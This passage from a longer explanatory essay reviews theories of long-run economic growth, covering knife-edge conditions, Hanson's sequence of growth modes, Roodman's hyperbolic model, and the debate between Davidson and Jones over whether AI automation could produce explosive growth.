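Some knife-edge conditions are reasonable, and Davidson reports that Growiec agrees. Davidson's example is constant returns to labour, capital and land. This condition is exact, but there is good reason to believe it, because a second identical factory with identical land and staff would double output. A thermostat is another example. An equation in which temperature always moves towards a set level describes a very stable system, yet it counts as knife-edge under Growiec's theorem because one can always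 add a term that breaks this behaviour. A knife-edge condition is a problem when the added term is plausible, as it clearly is for φ, since 0.9 and 1.1 are as natural as 1. Davidson concedes that such judgements are "more of an art than a science".

### Peretto's reply

A better defence of constant growth would identify a force that returns the economy to it after a disturbance. Pietro Peretto's *Robust endogenous growth* (2018) offers one. In its model, growth is constant for a "thick set" of parameter values, and the economy returns to its steady state from any starting point.

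The entry of new firms keeps growth constant. Each firm can spend money on improving its own technology, and these improvements have increasing returns for the economy as a whole. With a fixed number of firms, growth would accelerate without limit, as it does when φ is 1.5. But rising productivity raises profits, which attract new firms. Each firm then has a smaller share of the market and gains less from improving its technology. Research spreads over more firms, and growth slows. In the steady state, entry keeps the return on innovation within each firm constant, so growth is constant.

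Massari and Peretto (2026), in *Super-robust endogenous growth*, extend this to decreasing returns, where entry adjusts in the opposite direction. They also predict that an economy far from its steady growth rate should converge on it more slowly than one nearby if aggregate returns to firms' knowledge are increasing, and more quickly if they are decreasing. Their estimates for a panel of countries since the industrial revolution point to increasing returns. This supports the existence of the force that, in the model, would make growth explode if unchecked, but it is less direct evidence that the entry of firms checks it.

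Davidson calls the 2018 model impressive but doubts it because it makes each firm's fixed operating cost proportional to the level of technology. Peretto confirmed to him that the model would not give exponential growth if the cost rose with technology to the power 0.9, and thought the same was probably true of 1.1. If so, the model still needs a knife-edge condition, but in the cost equation instead of the research equation. The condition may be more plausible there, because with any other exponent fixed costs might grow to nearly all of a firm's costs or shrink to nothing, and neither seems likely. Nobody had worked through the mathematics when Davidson wrote his report.

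Other implications are harder to accept. The model predicts that the number of firms grows faster than the population, but a few large companies dominate markets such as search engines, chip production and pharmaceuticals. (Davidson allows that "firms" in the model might mean products.) Taken literally, the model also implies that starting companies has greatly slowed growth, because if a government banned new products and the economy kept investing the same share of output in better technology, output would reach infinity in finite time.

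*The Extreme Inefficiency of the Schumpeterian Solution to Scale Effects* (2026) turns this oddity into a general objection to models in which research effort is spread over a widening range of goods. Under standard assumptions, by the paper's calculation, permanently cutting the variety of goods back to early modern levels would be worth about as much as a hundredfold rise in living standards. A modeller can avoid this conclusion by assuming that research has severely diminishing returns, but the evidence for that is doubtful, and it comes close to assuming the answer. It is hard to believe that people have left such a large gain unused, so entry is probably not the main reason growth stays constant.

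A different sort of turnover may better explain a constant rate. In a model by Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues (2026), new firms introduce technologies and improve them until the improvements run out. Those firms then close, and entrants with new technologies replace them. Each technology hits diminishing returns, but the economy grows at a constant rate. The model formalizes the replacement story, in which people open and exhaust one mine after another. Growth still lasts only as long as entrants keep finding technologies with room for improvement.

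### Constant growth during automation

Under Uzawa's theorem, balanced growth requires technical progress to act as if it only made labour more productive, which is puzzling because machines keep improving and taking over work. Benjamin Jones (not Charles Jones of the 1929 exercise) and Xiaojie Liu offered a solution in *A Framework for Economic Growth with Capital-Embodied Technical Change* (2024). In their framework, machines take over tasks that people used to do and also get better at the tasks they already have.

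Automation and better machines have opposite effects on capital's share of income. Automation raises it because income from the newly automated tasks goes to capital instead of workers. Better machines lower it, as long as tasks are poor substitutes for one another, because the automated tasks become cheaper and spending shifts towards the tasks that are still expensive. When the two effects offset each other, the income shares stay constant and growth can be constant too, even though every invention was an improvement in capital.

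A toy version, in which tasks are fairly poor substitutes, makes the arithmetic visible. Let β be the share of tasks that machines do, K the amount of capital, Z the quality of the machines and L the number of workers. Output is then

Y = 1 / [β²/(ZK) + (1 − β)²/L]

Automation raises β. The second term shrinks, as if there were more workers, because the same people are concentrated on fewer tasks. The first term grows, as if there were less capital, because the same machines are spread over more tasks. Better machines offset this growth in the first term if Z rises in proportion to β². The net effect is then purely labour-augmenting, as Uzawa's theorem requires.

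If firms automate 1 percent of the remaining human tasks each year and the workforce is constant, effective labour, L/(1 − β)², grows at about 2 percent a year. On the balanced path, so does output per worker. If machines start with half of all tasks, they reach three quarters after about 70 years, and Z has to rise by a factor of 2.25 over that time. Automation continues forever, people always have some tasks left, and the growth rate stays constant.

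This result, however, depends on firms automating 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year. If they instead automate half a percent of all tasks each year, the first year looks the same, but after 50 years effective labour is growing at 4 percent, and after 100 years no human tasks are left. Growth stays constant only if the pace of automation is proportional to the tasks that remain, which is another exact condition that needs justifying. In a later automation model by Charles Jones and Tonetti, growth does accelerate, but remarkably slowly, because the tasks that people still do hold back total output.

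### Is steady growth a resting state?

A resting state is one that a system returns to after being disturbed. Solow's model has a convincing one, but it is a balance between capital and output. Technology in Romer's model has no resting state. If a disaster destroyed a tenth of all useful knowledge, growth would continue at 2 percent from the lower level and never make up the loss. If the number of researchers changed, the growth rate would change too, and nothing in the model would bring it back to 2 percent. Peretto's model does pull growth towards a steady rate, but the mechanism has implications that are very hard to accept.

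So theory supports the normal-pace view much less than the textbooks' emphasis on balanced growth suggests. After reading this literature, Davidson thought it more likely that the steady period is temporary and that slower or faster growth will follow. He gives about a 75 percent chance that a growing population, and so a growing number of researchers, ultimately produced the steady rate, and about a 25 percent chance that growth of roughly 2 percent will continue until 2100 even if population growth slows. These are one person's judgements, and the second allows for a mechanism that nobody has discovered yet.

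The knife-edge objection also concerns growth over an infinite horizon, and it is much weaker over a single century. If the number of researchers is fixed and growth starts at 2 percent, then after 100 years it falls to 1.7 percent with φ at 0.9 and rises to 2.5 percent with φ at 1.1. Drifts of that size are hard to see in data as noisy as the American series, and Growiec notes that no real data could reject a small enough departure from 1. For a forecast of roughly constant growth to 2100, φ therefore only has to be near 1.

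But the estimates Davidson cites are not near that value. One, based on ten thousand years of population and income data, is 0.5, and another, based on twentieth-century American research data, is about −2. If the number of researchers had stayed fixed, growth would have fallen within a century from 2 percent to 1 percent under the first estimate and to 0.3 percent under the second. Growth did not fall like that, so if either estimate is roughly right, something else was rising fast enough to sustain it.

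## The view that steady growth is one mode in a sequence

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, describes the past two million years as a short series of growth modes, each with its own nearly constant rate. Foraging gave way to farming, and farming to industry. Each new mode grew more than a hundred times as fast as the one it replaced. If that is right, 2 percent growth is a feature of the present mode, and a faster mode could replace it.

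### Adding up exponentials

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, first treats gross world product as a sum of separate parts that each double at a fixed interval:

W(t) = c₁ × 2^(t/d₁) + c₂ × 2^(t/d₂) + …

Here c is a part's size at the start and d is its doubling time. The growth rate of the total is an average of the parts' growth rates, weighted by their shares of output. A part with a tiny share therefore has almost no effect on the total, however fast it grows.

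Suppose an economy has an old sector worth 1,000,000 that grows 2 percent a year and a new sector worth 1 that grows 15 percent a year, doubling about every five years.

| Year | New sector's share of output | Growth of total output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 2.00% |
| 50 | 0.04% | 2.01% |
| 75 | 0.8% | 2.1% |
| 90 | 4.7% | 2.6% |
| 100 | 14% | 3.8% |
| 115 | 49% | 8.4% |
| 130 | 86% | 13.1% |
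| 150 | 98% | 14.8% |

For the first 75 years, the new sector adds at most about a tenth of a percentage point to growth, too little to distinguish from ordinary booms and slumps. Then, between years 100 and 130, it doubles six times and its share of output rises from 14 to 86 percent. Each sector grows at a constant rate throughout. If the new sector had started at 10 instead of 1, it would have become the larger sector 19 years sooner, yet total output in year 50 would have been less than half a percent higher.

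Economies always contain some sectors that grow much faster than the whole. Hanson thinks nearly all of them slow down as the size of the surrounding economy limits them, and that only a handful in history have raised the whole economy's growth rate to their own. Science is one candidate for the fast sector behind industrial growth. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world product was doubling about once a century. Hanson calls this evidence weak, and it is, because anyone who searches through enough historical data series will find one with the right doubling time.

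### The fitted doubling times

Hanson fitted the model to 54 estimates of world product. Most come from the economic historian Bradford De Long, who derived them from population estimates. For years before 10,000 BC, Hanson substituted newer population figures that draw on genetic evidence.

A sum of four terms fits well, but the term with a 58-year doubling time doesn't match any obvious stage of history. It seems to be there only because the change from farming to industry was too gradual for a plain sum. Hanson therefore tried a second version, which combines two modes x and y as (x^a + y^a)^(1/a), a form economists call constant elasticity of substitution (CES). When a is 1, this is the plain sum. The switch between modes is sharper when a is larger and very slow when a is close to zero. The table gives each mode's doubling time and the date when it became the largest.

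| Mode | Doubling time, plain sum | Largest from | Doubling time, CES | Largest from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 230,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Unnamed | 58 years | AD 1730 | none | none |
| Industry | 15 years | AD 1903 | 6.3 years | AD 2020 |

The fitted value of a is 2.4 for the start of farming and 0.094 for the start of industry. Hanson explains the difference by arguing that farming displaced hunting because both needed the same land, whereas better farming freed workers for industry, which supplied farms with better tools.

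These doubling times are for world product, which also grows when population rises and poorer countries catch up, so they cannot be compared directly with the 35 years that frontier income per person takes to double. A 15-year doubling time means growth of 4.7 percent a year. Nearly all the growth in the farming mode was in population, so a history of frontier income per person alone would contain one transition, from almost no growth to about 2 percent a year.

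### A steady century seen from inside a mode

Growth within a mode is steady by definition. If Hanson is right, output doubled about every nine centuries from 4000 BC to AD 1500. Even with perfect records, a forecast made in 1500 by extending that rate would have held for only about two hundred years before becoming badly wrong.

The steady growth since 1870 fits a sequence of modes better than it fits a continuous acceleration, which has no long periods of constant growth rates. But it gives very little information about when the next mode will start. In the numerical example, total growth is about 2 percent whether the new sector is 40 or 400 years from taking over. A forecaster who accepts Hanson's view can therefore expect 2 percent growth next year without having a good reason to expect it in 2100.

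Hanson, however, prefers the CES version, in which the world is halfway through a slow transition rather than in a settled mode, and growth is still rising. That version implies that world output should have grown by 5 to 6 percent a year from 2000 to 2020, while the four-term sum implies about 4.6 percent. According to David Roodman's account of long-run growth for Open Philanthropy, world output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is 3.7 percent a year. Both versions overestimated growth, the CES version by a wider margin.

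The plain sum did better in an earlier test. Hanson refitted both models using only data up to 1900 and compared their forecasts with the 37-fold rise in world product over the twentieth century. The plain sum predicted a 35-fold rise. The CES version predicted a 22-fold rise, mainly because it put the crossover to industry in 2060 instead of 2020. Industry was already well under way by 1900, so the test shows that a mode can be projected for a long time once it is visible. A test of whether anyone can see a new mode coming would have to use only data up to about 1700.

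### Projecting the next mode

Hanson projects the next transition by assuming that it will resemble earlier ones. To get a third example, he adds a mode before foraging, in which the largest animal brains doubled in size every 34 million years. In the CES version, growth sped up by a factor of roughly 150 to 240 at each of the three transitions. Another speed-up of that size would cut the doubling time of the world economy from 6.3 years to between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. The plain sum gives a much wider range, from under three weeks to four years.

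The predicted dates for the next transition vary even more. They are 1963, 1976, 1996, 2032, 2066, 2067, 2072, 2075, 2120 or 2162, depending on the version of the model, what the forecaster assumes to be similar across modes, and which past mode the forecast is based on. Three of those dates had passed when Hanson wrote. He concedes that the model is worse at predicting timing than growth rates.

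The obvious objection is that two economic transitions, plus one in the size of animal brains, are far too few to estimate anything from. Holden Karnofsky, who is sympathetic to the idea of a coming acceleration, admits in *A note on historical economic growth* (Cold Takes) that there are no very strong reasons to expect growth modes to follow a regular pattern, though he still considers Hanson's extrapolation a reasonable best guess. The two-week figure is too precise to rely on, but growth has changed speed enormously before, and people living in the older mode could not have seen the change coming in total output.

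### How much of the early record is data

Estimates for the distant past rest on very little evidence. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) identifies only two careful attempts to estimate world output over the long run, De Long's and Angus Maddison's. Maddison relied heavily on a 1978 population atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones for the years before 1500, and De Long's series uses the same atlas back to 10,000 BC. McEvedy and Jones acknowledged that they had occasionally "pulled numbers out of the sky."

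Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, traced some of these numbers to their source. As far as Garfinkel could tell, the population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC in a well-known 1993 paper by the economist Michael Kremer come from a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. For the foraging era, Hanson had only two population estimates: about ten thousand people two million years ago and about half a million some 750,000 years ago. An exponential curve can fit any two points, so the steady growth of the foraging mode is largely an assumption.

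This weakens Hanson's growth rates more than his general picture. Output clearly grew far more slowly before farming than after industrialisation, but the data cannot establish that growth held steady in between.

### Roodman's re-examination

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, objects to the model itself. Roodman observes that if the plain sum is a literal description, the processes behind farming and industry already existed among our ape-like ancestors two million years ago and took different lengths of time to become visible. This is hard to believe, because an industrial sector that doubles every 15 years shrinks by a factor of about 10²⁰ when traced back from 1903 to 903, when it would have produced far less than a penny's worth of goods.

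Hanson suggests that a new mode may be impossible until the economy reaches some minimum size, density or level of technology. Alternatively, a larger economy may offer more chances for one to begin. Either idea explains why industry did not begin in the Stone Age, but the fitted equation includes neither.

The other problem is statistical. In a comment on Garfinkel's essay, Roodman points out that any curve fits any history if an error term can absorb the differences. To say that one curve fits better, a modeller has to specify how the errors should behave, usually that they should be independent of each other. Hanson did not specify this. He reports an average error of 1.8 percent for the four-term sum and 10 percent for the best hyperbolic curve, but the sum has eight adjustable numbers and a standard hyperbolic curve has three. Hanson also notes that the remaining errors come mainly from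 fluctuations lasting 500 to 1,500 years. Neighbouring errors are therefore related, which Roodman describes as a warning sign.

Yet Roodman's results give Hanson some support. Roodman built a model of smoothly accelerating growth with random shocks, then repeatedly fitted it to the data before a given date and compared its prediction with the next observation. World product in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the predicted range. The values for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile, and the four since 1990 were all low. Random shocks should not produce runs like these. Roodman accepted that accelerations "may be best seen as episodic", but said he knew of no simple theory that generates repeated episodes.

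Hanson also doubts that the choice between modes and smooth acceleration matters much for the distant future. If each mode lasts ten doublings and grows 150 times as fast as the one before, a mode with a two-week doubling time lasts 20 weeks, the next lasts less than a day, and all the later ones together last only minutes. Output would reach infinity in finite time, as it does on a hyperbolic curve. He expects physical limits to stop the sequence first, probably within a few decades of the next transition.

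### A single step change

Garfinkel's alternative is a stronger objection because it leaves no established sequence of growth modes. He concludes that growth certainly rose in the centuries around the industrial revolution, but that a one-off transition explains the evidence at least as well as a long-standing acceleration does. He thinks growth before those centuries was most likely irregular and below some rough ceiling, with no clean exponential modes. On this reading, economic history contains only one well-documented change in the speed of growth, which is not enough to show how often such changes happen or how large they tend to be. Garfinkel sees less reason than Hanson to expect another.

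The AI researcher Paul Christiano disputed this in a reply. He argues that the data after 1500, which are the most reliable, show continuous acceleration and that a series of three exponentials fits them very badly. He also suspects that people take separate modes seriously mostly because of a folk belief, no better grounded than the numbers Garfinkel rejects, that the agricultural and industrial revolutions were sudden.

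However, the poor fit after 1500 could arise because countries industrialised at different dates, beginning with Britain, which had a small share of the world's population. Even if growth jumped abruptly in each country, the world total would have risen gradually. That would also explain why Hanson's CES version needs such a slow transition to industry. This does not show that there were three modes, but it makes a smooth world total weak evidence against sudden changes.

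### Telling modes from smooth acceleration

Better data on the farming era would help most in deciding between Hanson's model and smooth acceleration. Under Hanson's model, output should have grown no faster in AD 1000 than in 2000 BC, apart from temporary ups and downs, whereas under smooth acceleration it should have grown noticeably faster. Existing estimates do show faster growth after the year 1, but they are too rough to decide between the two. If population really doubled every 900 years, it would have multiplied by 3.2 between the year 1 and 1500. An error of a factor of 1.5 in the starting figure could then put the estimated doubling time anywhere from about 670 to 1,390 years.

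Records for single regions could avoid the blurring caused by adding countries together. Sharp local jumps at different dates, each followed by a long stretch of steady growth, would support the view that growth comes in modes. Garfinkel collected archaeological series based on radiocarbon dates, and Roodman was struck by the distinct accelerations they show in various regions. Christiano distrusts these series because a population that changes how it lives also changes what it leaves behind for archaeologists to date.

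A new mode should also be visible in its own sector before it shows up in total output. Christiano imagines an automated part of the economy that doubles every one or two years. By the time it makes up a tenth of output, it adds about 5 percentage points to annual growth, and a year or two later about 10. Tracking individual sectors would give years of warning, where GDP alone would give very little, but it would also produce many false alarms from sectors that grow fast and then level off.

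Each further decade of steady growth makes an unbroken acceleration less plausible. But it does not favour a sequence of modes over every alternative, because growth would also look steady if it had once accelerated smoothly and whatever drove the acceleration had since stopped.

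## The view that steady growth is a stalled acceleration

In the data that Davidson uses, world output first grew faster than 0.03 percent a year around 5000 BC, faster than 0.3 percent around 1400, and faster than 3 percent shortly after 1900. The first tenfold rise in the growth rate took more than six thousand years and the second about five hundred. If the time had shortened by the same factor again, the third rise would have taken about 40 years, and growth would have reached 30 percent a year in the 1940s. The world economy actually grew by 3.7 percent a year from 2000 to 2019.

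Davidson sees a conflict between two trends, steady growth in frontier income and accelerating growth in world output. He explains both by the feedback between population and ideas, which failed when birth rates fell in the late nineteenth century. On this reading, growth could accelerate again if something restored the feedback.

### Growth that depends on size

The accelerating trend has a simple equation:

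growth rate of Y = s × Y^B

Y is world output, s is a constant, and B determines how strongly the growth rate depends on the size of the economy. Growth is exponential if B is zero and hyperbolic if B is positive. With B at 0.5, a 16-fold rise in output multiplies the growth rate by the square root of 16, or 4, so an economy that grew 1 percent a year at an output of 100 should grow 4 percent a year at an output of 1,600.

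World output rose about 37-fold in the twentieth century. If the earlier acceleration had continued, that would have raised the growth rate sixfold. Instead, growth was about 3 percent near the start of the century and less than a percentage point higher after its end.

The equation also implies a date when output becomes infinite. If output grows at rate g, the growth rate itself grows at rate B × g, and that date is 1/(B × g) years away. With B at 0.5 and growth at 2 percent, that is 100 years. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* puts B between 0.5 and 0.75, using De Long's estimates of world output. The growth trend from 1300 to 1950 implied infinite output in the later part of the twentieth century, a date that has already passed.

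### Roodman's fitted model

*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) fits this kind of equation to world output from 10,000 BC to 2019. The fitted value of B is 0.55, so each doubling of world output raises the growth rate by about 46 percent. Because the model includes random shocks, simulated histories from the same starting point differ enormously. In one, output explodes by 3000 BC, and in others it has not done so by AD 5000.

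When the model starts from actual output in 2019, its median date for infinite output is 2047. Its median date for the first year of explosive growth, above 30 percent, is 2043, with an 80 percent range of 2034 to 2065. These are 2020 results, and Roodman does not take them literally. Robert Solow once mocked models in which output exceeds "any stated bound before Christmas". Roodman replies that an infinity shows where a model stops being accurate, and that the model may still be informative before that point. When he adds natural resources that growth depletes, output shoots up and then collapses. He reads the explosion as a sign that the world economy is unstable, and thinks output could plunge as well as spike.

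The four low values since 1990 fit the model somewhat poorly. All were between the 20th and 30th percentiles of its predicted range, while the value for 1980 was close to the middle. If the model were right, the chance of four in a row below the 30th percentile would be under 1 percent, but this overstates the misfit because one picks out such a run only after seeing it.

Roodman's model fits frontier income worse than it fits world output. Davidson reports that when Roodman fitted it to French GDP per person, every observation after 1870 fell below the median prediction, most of them between the 20th and 35th percentiles. Catch-up growth in poorer countries had kept the world total closer to the old trend. Davidson estimates that world growth has not accelerated for about 50 years, during which output rose 5.4-fold. At the frontier, growth has not accelerated for about 120 years, and output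 rose 10- to 15-fold in that time, which makes the departure from trend two or three times as large.

The modern pause in acceleration is by far the longest when measured by how much output rose during it, which is the relevant measure because growth in the equation depends on output, not time. Growth was also slow from 200 BC to AD 1000 and zero from 1200 to 1400. Both of those pauses ended, but output rose only 1.7-fold during the first.

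The misfit also makes the 2043 forecast too early. Roodman's model calculates growth from the level of output alone, and its median prediction for growth in 2020 was 7.1 percent, about twice the actual rate in the preceding years. With B at 0.55, an economy growing at 7.1 percent would reach infinite output in 26 years, and one growing at 3.5 percent would take 52. Davidson built a variant that starts from the actual growth rate and changes it by amounts drawn at random from history, with more weight on recent centuries. Its median date for explosive growth is 2093, with a 10 percent chance by 2036 and a 15 percent chance that it never happens.

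### People and ideas

Both forecasts assume that whatever drove the old acceleration is still at work, and Davidson thinks it is not. In a farming economy, extra food mostly kept more children alive, so better technology raised the population and left living standards about where they were. A stripped-down version of Michael Kremer's 1993 growth model shows what follows. Let output be

Y = A × L^½

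where A is technology and L is the number of people. Land is fixed, so doubling the population less than doubles output. Suppose each person needs one unit of output to live and the population grows until nothing is left over. Then Y equals L, and both equal A². If each person adds a fixed amount δ to technology every year, technology grows at the rate δL/A, which is δA. Output grows twice as fast as technology, at 2δ × Y^½.

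That is the hyperbolic equation with B equal to 0.5. It corresponds to φ = 0 in the ideas production function described earlier. In that case growth would keep slowing if the number of people stayed fixed, so all the acceleration comes from the rising number of people.

From about 1880, birth rates in the leading economies fell even as incomes rose. More output made people richer and better educated but no longer increased their number. If the population grows 1 percent a year regardless of output, technology still grows at the rate δL/A. This rate rises when the population grows faster than technology and falls when it grows more slowly, so it settles at 1 percent. The same model therefore produces acceleration before the demographic transition and steady growth after it. Few rival explanations of the constant rate explain both, which is the main reason to take the view seriously.

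The dates fit this view reasonably well. Frontier growth stopped accelerating around 1900, a couple of decades after birth rates there began to fall. For the world as a whole, the change came later. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a hyperbolic curve to world population since the time of Jesus and jokingly predicted that the population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Population growth instead peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and, by Roodman's account, had fallen by half by 2020.

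Kremer also found a test of the mechanism that does not depend on estimates of world output. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age isolated five regions from one another: Afro-Eurasia, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island. If people produce ideas, the regions that began with more people should have ended up with better technology. By 1500, the ranking by technology matched the ranking by initial population exactly, which would happen by chance once in 120 times. Davidson acknowledges that there may be other reasons for the match, such as Eurasia's better supply of plants and animals to domesticate.

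### Why machines might restart it

Industrial economies can turn output into machines as easily as farming economies turned it into people. But a tractor replaces only the farm worker's labour and can't help invent a better tractor. People who hold this view expect artificial intelligence to be different, because a machine that could do any job, including research, would add to both the workforce and the number of inventors. Economies could then turn output into more of both, as they did before 1880.

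Roodman illustrates the effect with an economy that has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, investment doubles all four. Twice the labour, capital and skills produce twice the output, and twice the technology doubles it again, to four. The next generation has four times as much to invest, so each input rises by four units, from two to six. Output rises ninefold, to 36, compared with fourfold in the previous generation, even though the share of income invested has not changed.

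In 2021, Davidson put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at about 30 percent, adding that on another day he might have said 15 or 60. He thought growth would most likely slow without AI that can replace workers very widely.

### Was the cause added afterwards?

A sceptic can say that the hyperbolic curve failed and that its defenders then made an excuse for it. This is partly fair. Von Foerster's curve was a real forecast, and it went wrong almost at once. Every model that includes the demographic transition came after the slowdown.

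Still, the fall in birth rates is an observed fact rather than an assumption added to save the theory, and economists had combined it with the ideas feedback well before Roodman fitted his curve. In a model that Charles Jones published in 2001, population growth first rises with income and then falls. In Oded Galor and David Weil's model of 2000, fast technical progress makes schooling more valuable, so parents have fewer children and educate them better. Both models produce accelerating growth followed by steady growth.

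The acceleration may also have ended because ideas became much harder to find at about the same time as the demographic transition. Davidson concluded that the demographic transition mattered more. In the Kremer-style model, even if φ is −2, the pessimistic estimate from twentieth-century American data, growth still accelerates as long as land's share of income is below a third. In a modern industrial economy it is far below that. So if twentieth-century populations had kept growing in step with output, the growing difficulty of finding ideas would not have stopped the acceleration on its own. Land mattered much more in the farming era, so the model produces acceleration in that period only if ideas were easier to find than they are now.

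### Weak data and a single step

Garfinkel's criticism of the early population figures applies even more strongly to this view than to Hanson's, because this view depends on growth having sped up within the farming era. Moving all the data points to the tops or bottoms of their margins of error shifts the median date in Roodman's forecast by less than five years. But this is little evidence that the forecast is robust, because fitting his equation to any series with very slow growth long ago and fast growth now will produce an explosion.

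A better check is to fit the model to part of the record. Davidson did this with the data before and after the industrial revolution:

| Data used | Fitted B | Rise in growth rate per doubling of output | Median date of explosive growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC to 2020 | 0.55 | 46% | 2043 |
| 10,000 BC to 1600 | 0.18 | 13% | 2951 |
| 1800 to 2020 | 0.03 | 2% | 2213 |

Growth depended only weakly on size before 1600 and hardly at all after 1800. Much of the acceleration in the full series therefore comes from the two centuries in between, as it would if industrialisation had been a single step. But the pre-1600 estimate is very fragile. When Davidson started that series in 5000 BC instead of 10,000 BC, B, the estimated dependence of growth on size, rose from 0.18 to 0.50. The later start drops one highly conjectural observation from Roodman's series.

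Davidson replies that someone who believes in a single step still has to explain why there could not be another. He also thinks the two accounts can be combined, and Charles Jones's model fits the industrial revolution better when it includes an improvement in the rewards for inventors. But if growth did not accelerate before 1600, history offers little evidence that the feedback between people and ideas was ever strong enough to speed growth up, and the case for a restart would depend on theory.

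### Benjamin Jones's review

Benjamin Jones, who reviewed Davidson's report, accepts in *Comments on "Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?"* that growth has accelerated a great deal, but he objects to measuring the change as a ratio. Going from 0.3 to 3 percent is a tenfold rise. If the earlier rate was really 0.03 percent, the rise was a hundredfold, and if it was zero, the ratio is infinite. History reliably shows that growth can rise by about 3 percentage points, but it has never risen by anything close to 30.

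Davidson answered that an economist in 1600 could have ruled out 3 percent growth with the same argument. He also suggested counting only growth rates that lasted through several doublings of output, which excludes arbitrarily low ones. His answer is a good reply to anyone who calls 30 percent growth impossible because it is unprecedented, but it gives no positive reason to expect such growth. Davidson also said the objection made him less inclined to rely on the ratio.

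Jones then considers 30 percent growth, which would raise income about 700-fold in 25 years. He rounds this to a thousandfold. American income is now about 100 times what people need to survive, so those 25 years would have to bring ten times the gains of all human history. Most equipment would become obsolete within a few years, and the owners and workers who depended on it would try to block the change. Davidson points out that much past progress went into feeding more people, which Jones concedes. Davidson also thinks one region that allowed full automation would be enough to overcome political resistance, because others would have to copy it or become a small part of the world economy.

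They also disagreed about which kind of growth they were discussing. Davidson noted that some people already consume more than $1 million worth of goods a year, about 100 times the world average. Raising everyone to that level would multiply world income a hundredfold with little new invention. Jones replied that this is catch-up growth. Poor countries mostly stay poor because of corruption, conflict and weak property rights, and he had seen no argument that AI would fix those problems.

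Jones puts most weight on bottlenecks. In 2018 an Illinois farmer harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with one machine, yet such feats barely affect GDP, because food has become cheap and farming has shrunk from about half of the economy to a couple of percent. The things people still want but cannot easily produce come to dominate the economy. Jones calculated that if AI did half of all tasks with infinite productivity, income per person would rise by only 50 percent. Davidson calculated a fourfold rise. The result depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily plentiful goods can stand in for scarce ones. Davidson used an elasticity of two-thirds, while a value of about 0.37 in the same formula gives Jones's figure.

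Even a fourfold rise would sustain 30 percent growth for only about five years. After that, growth would stay explosive only if machines took over more of the remaining tasks, and Jones doubts they could do so fast enough. Adding self-driving cars does not shorten a trip across town, and a theory that needs a new particle collider has to wait until someone builds one. By the end of the exchange, he found a decade or so of 30 percent growth more plausible than sustained growth at that rate, which would multiply income 250 billion times over a century.

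## The view that frontier growth will slow

Charles Jones (2022), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, argues that most American growth since 1950 came from increases in factors that have an upper limit, such as years of schooling. Americans born in the 1880s spent about seven years in school, and those born in the 1970s spent almost 14. Another doubling would keep people in school until their mid-thirties. On this view, growth will fall well below 2 percent as these increases end, to a rate that depends on how fast the population grows.

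### Growth that needs more researchers every year

When φ in the ideas production function is below 1, growth keeps slowing unless the number of researchers rises. A fuller version of the equation also allows for researchers who duplicate one another's work:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^φ

A is again the level of technology and L the number of researchers. The exponent λ (lambda) reflects how much researchers duplicate each other's work. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the number of ideas they produce a year. If λ is 0.5, they produce only 41 percent more, perhaps because rival teams chase the same discovery.

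Dividing by A gives the growth rate of technology:

g = δL^λ A^(φ − 1)

Suppose the number of researchers grows at rate n. Then L^λ grows at rate λn, while A^(φ − 1) shrinks at rate (1 − φ)g. Growth is constant only if the two cancel, so that λn = (1 − φ)g, or

g = λn/(1 − φ)

In this model, unlike Romer's, growth returns to the rate given by the formula. If technology grows faster than that, ideas get harder to find more quickly than new researchers arrive, and growth slows. If it grows more slowly, the extra researchers more than make up for the difficulty, and growth picks up. Doubling the share of workers in research therefore raises growth for a while and income permanently, but leaves the long-run growth rate unchanged.

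The share of people who do research cannot rise forever, so in the long run n equals the population growth rate. Economists call this theory semi-endogenous growth because research produces the growth, but population growth determines its rate, and the model takes population growth as given.

For the American economy, Jones uses a λ of 1 and a φ of about −2. If the population grows 1 percent a year, long-run growth is 1/(1 + 2), or about 0.3 percent a year. At that rate, income takes about two centuries to double, compared with 35 years at 2 percent growth.

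This forecast needs only the ratio λ/(1 − φ), which can be estimated roughly from past growth. Fernald and Jones estimate that from 1950 to 2007 the stock of ideas grew 1.61 percent a year while the number of researchers in the advanced countries grew 4.2 percent. The ratio of these rates is 0.38, so 1 percent population growth would support a little under 0.4 percent income growth.

The separate values of λ and φ affect how long the slowdown takes. Suppose new ideas now add 1 percent a year to income and the long-run rate is a third of a percent. A formula in Jones's review implies that growth falls halfway to the long-run rate in about 29 years if λ is 1 and φ is −2. If λ is 0.5 and φ is −0.5, the long-run rate is the same, but falling halfway takes about 58 years. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of methods, cites pooled estimates that show fairly strong duplication and only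 weakly diminishing returns to the stock of ideas. Those estimates suggest a slow decline.

The relevant population in the formula is that of all the countries that do frontier research, because ideas cross borders. Jones therefore does not expect economic growth in Kenya or Luxembourg to follow that country's own birth rate.

Better researchers could in principle take the place of more researchers. But if each year of schooling makes a researcher about 5 percent more productive, 20 years of schooling raises every researcher's productivity by a fixed multiple and produces no further growth. Endless growth in researcher quality would require the exact condition on learning in Lucas's model, for which Jones sees essentially no evidence.

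Jones also responds to the objection that this theory has its own knife-edge condition, that population must grow in exact proportion to its size. Jones argues that proportional growth is natural for populations, but not for machines or ideas, because people reproduce, as cells do. This is a good reason to think exponential population growth is possible, but it is a poor forecast because birth rates have fallen since 1880.

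### Are ideas getting harder to find?

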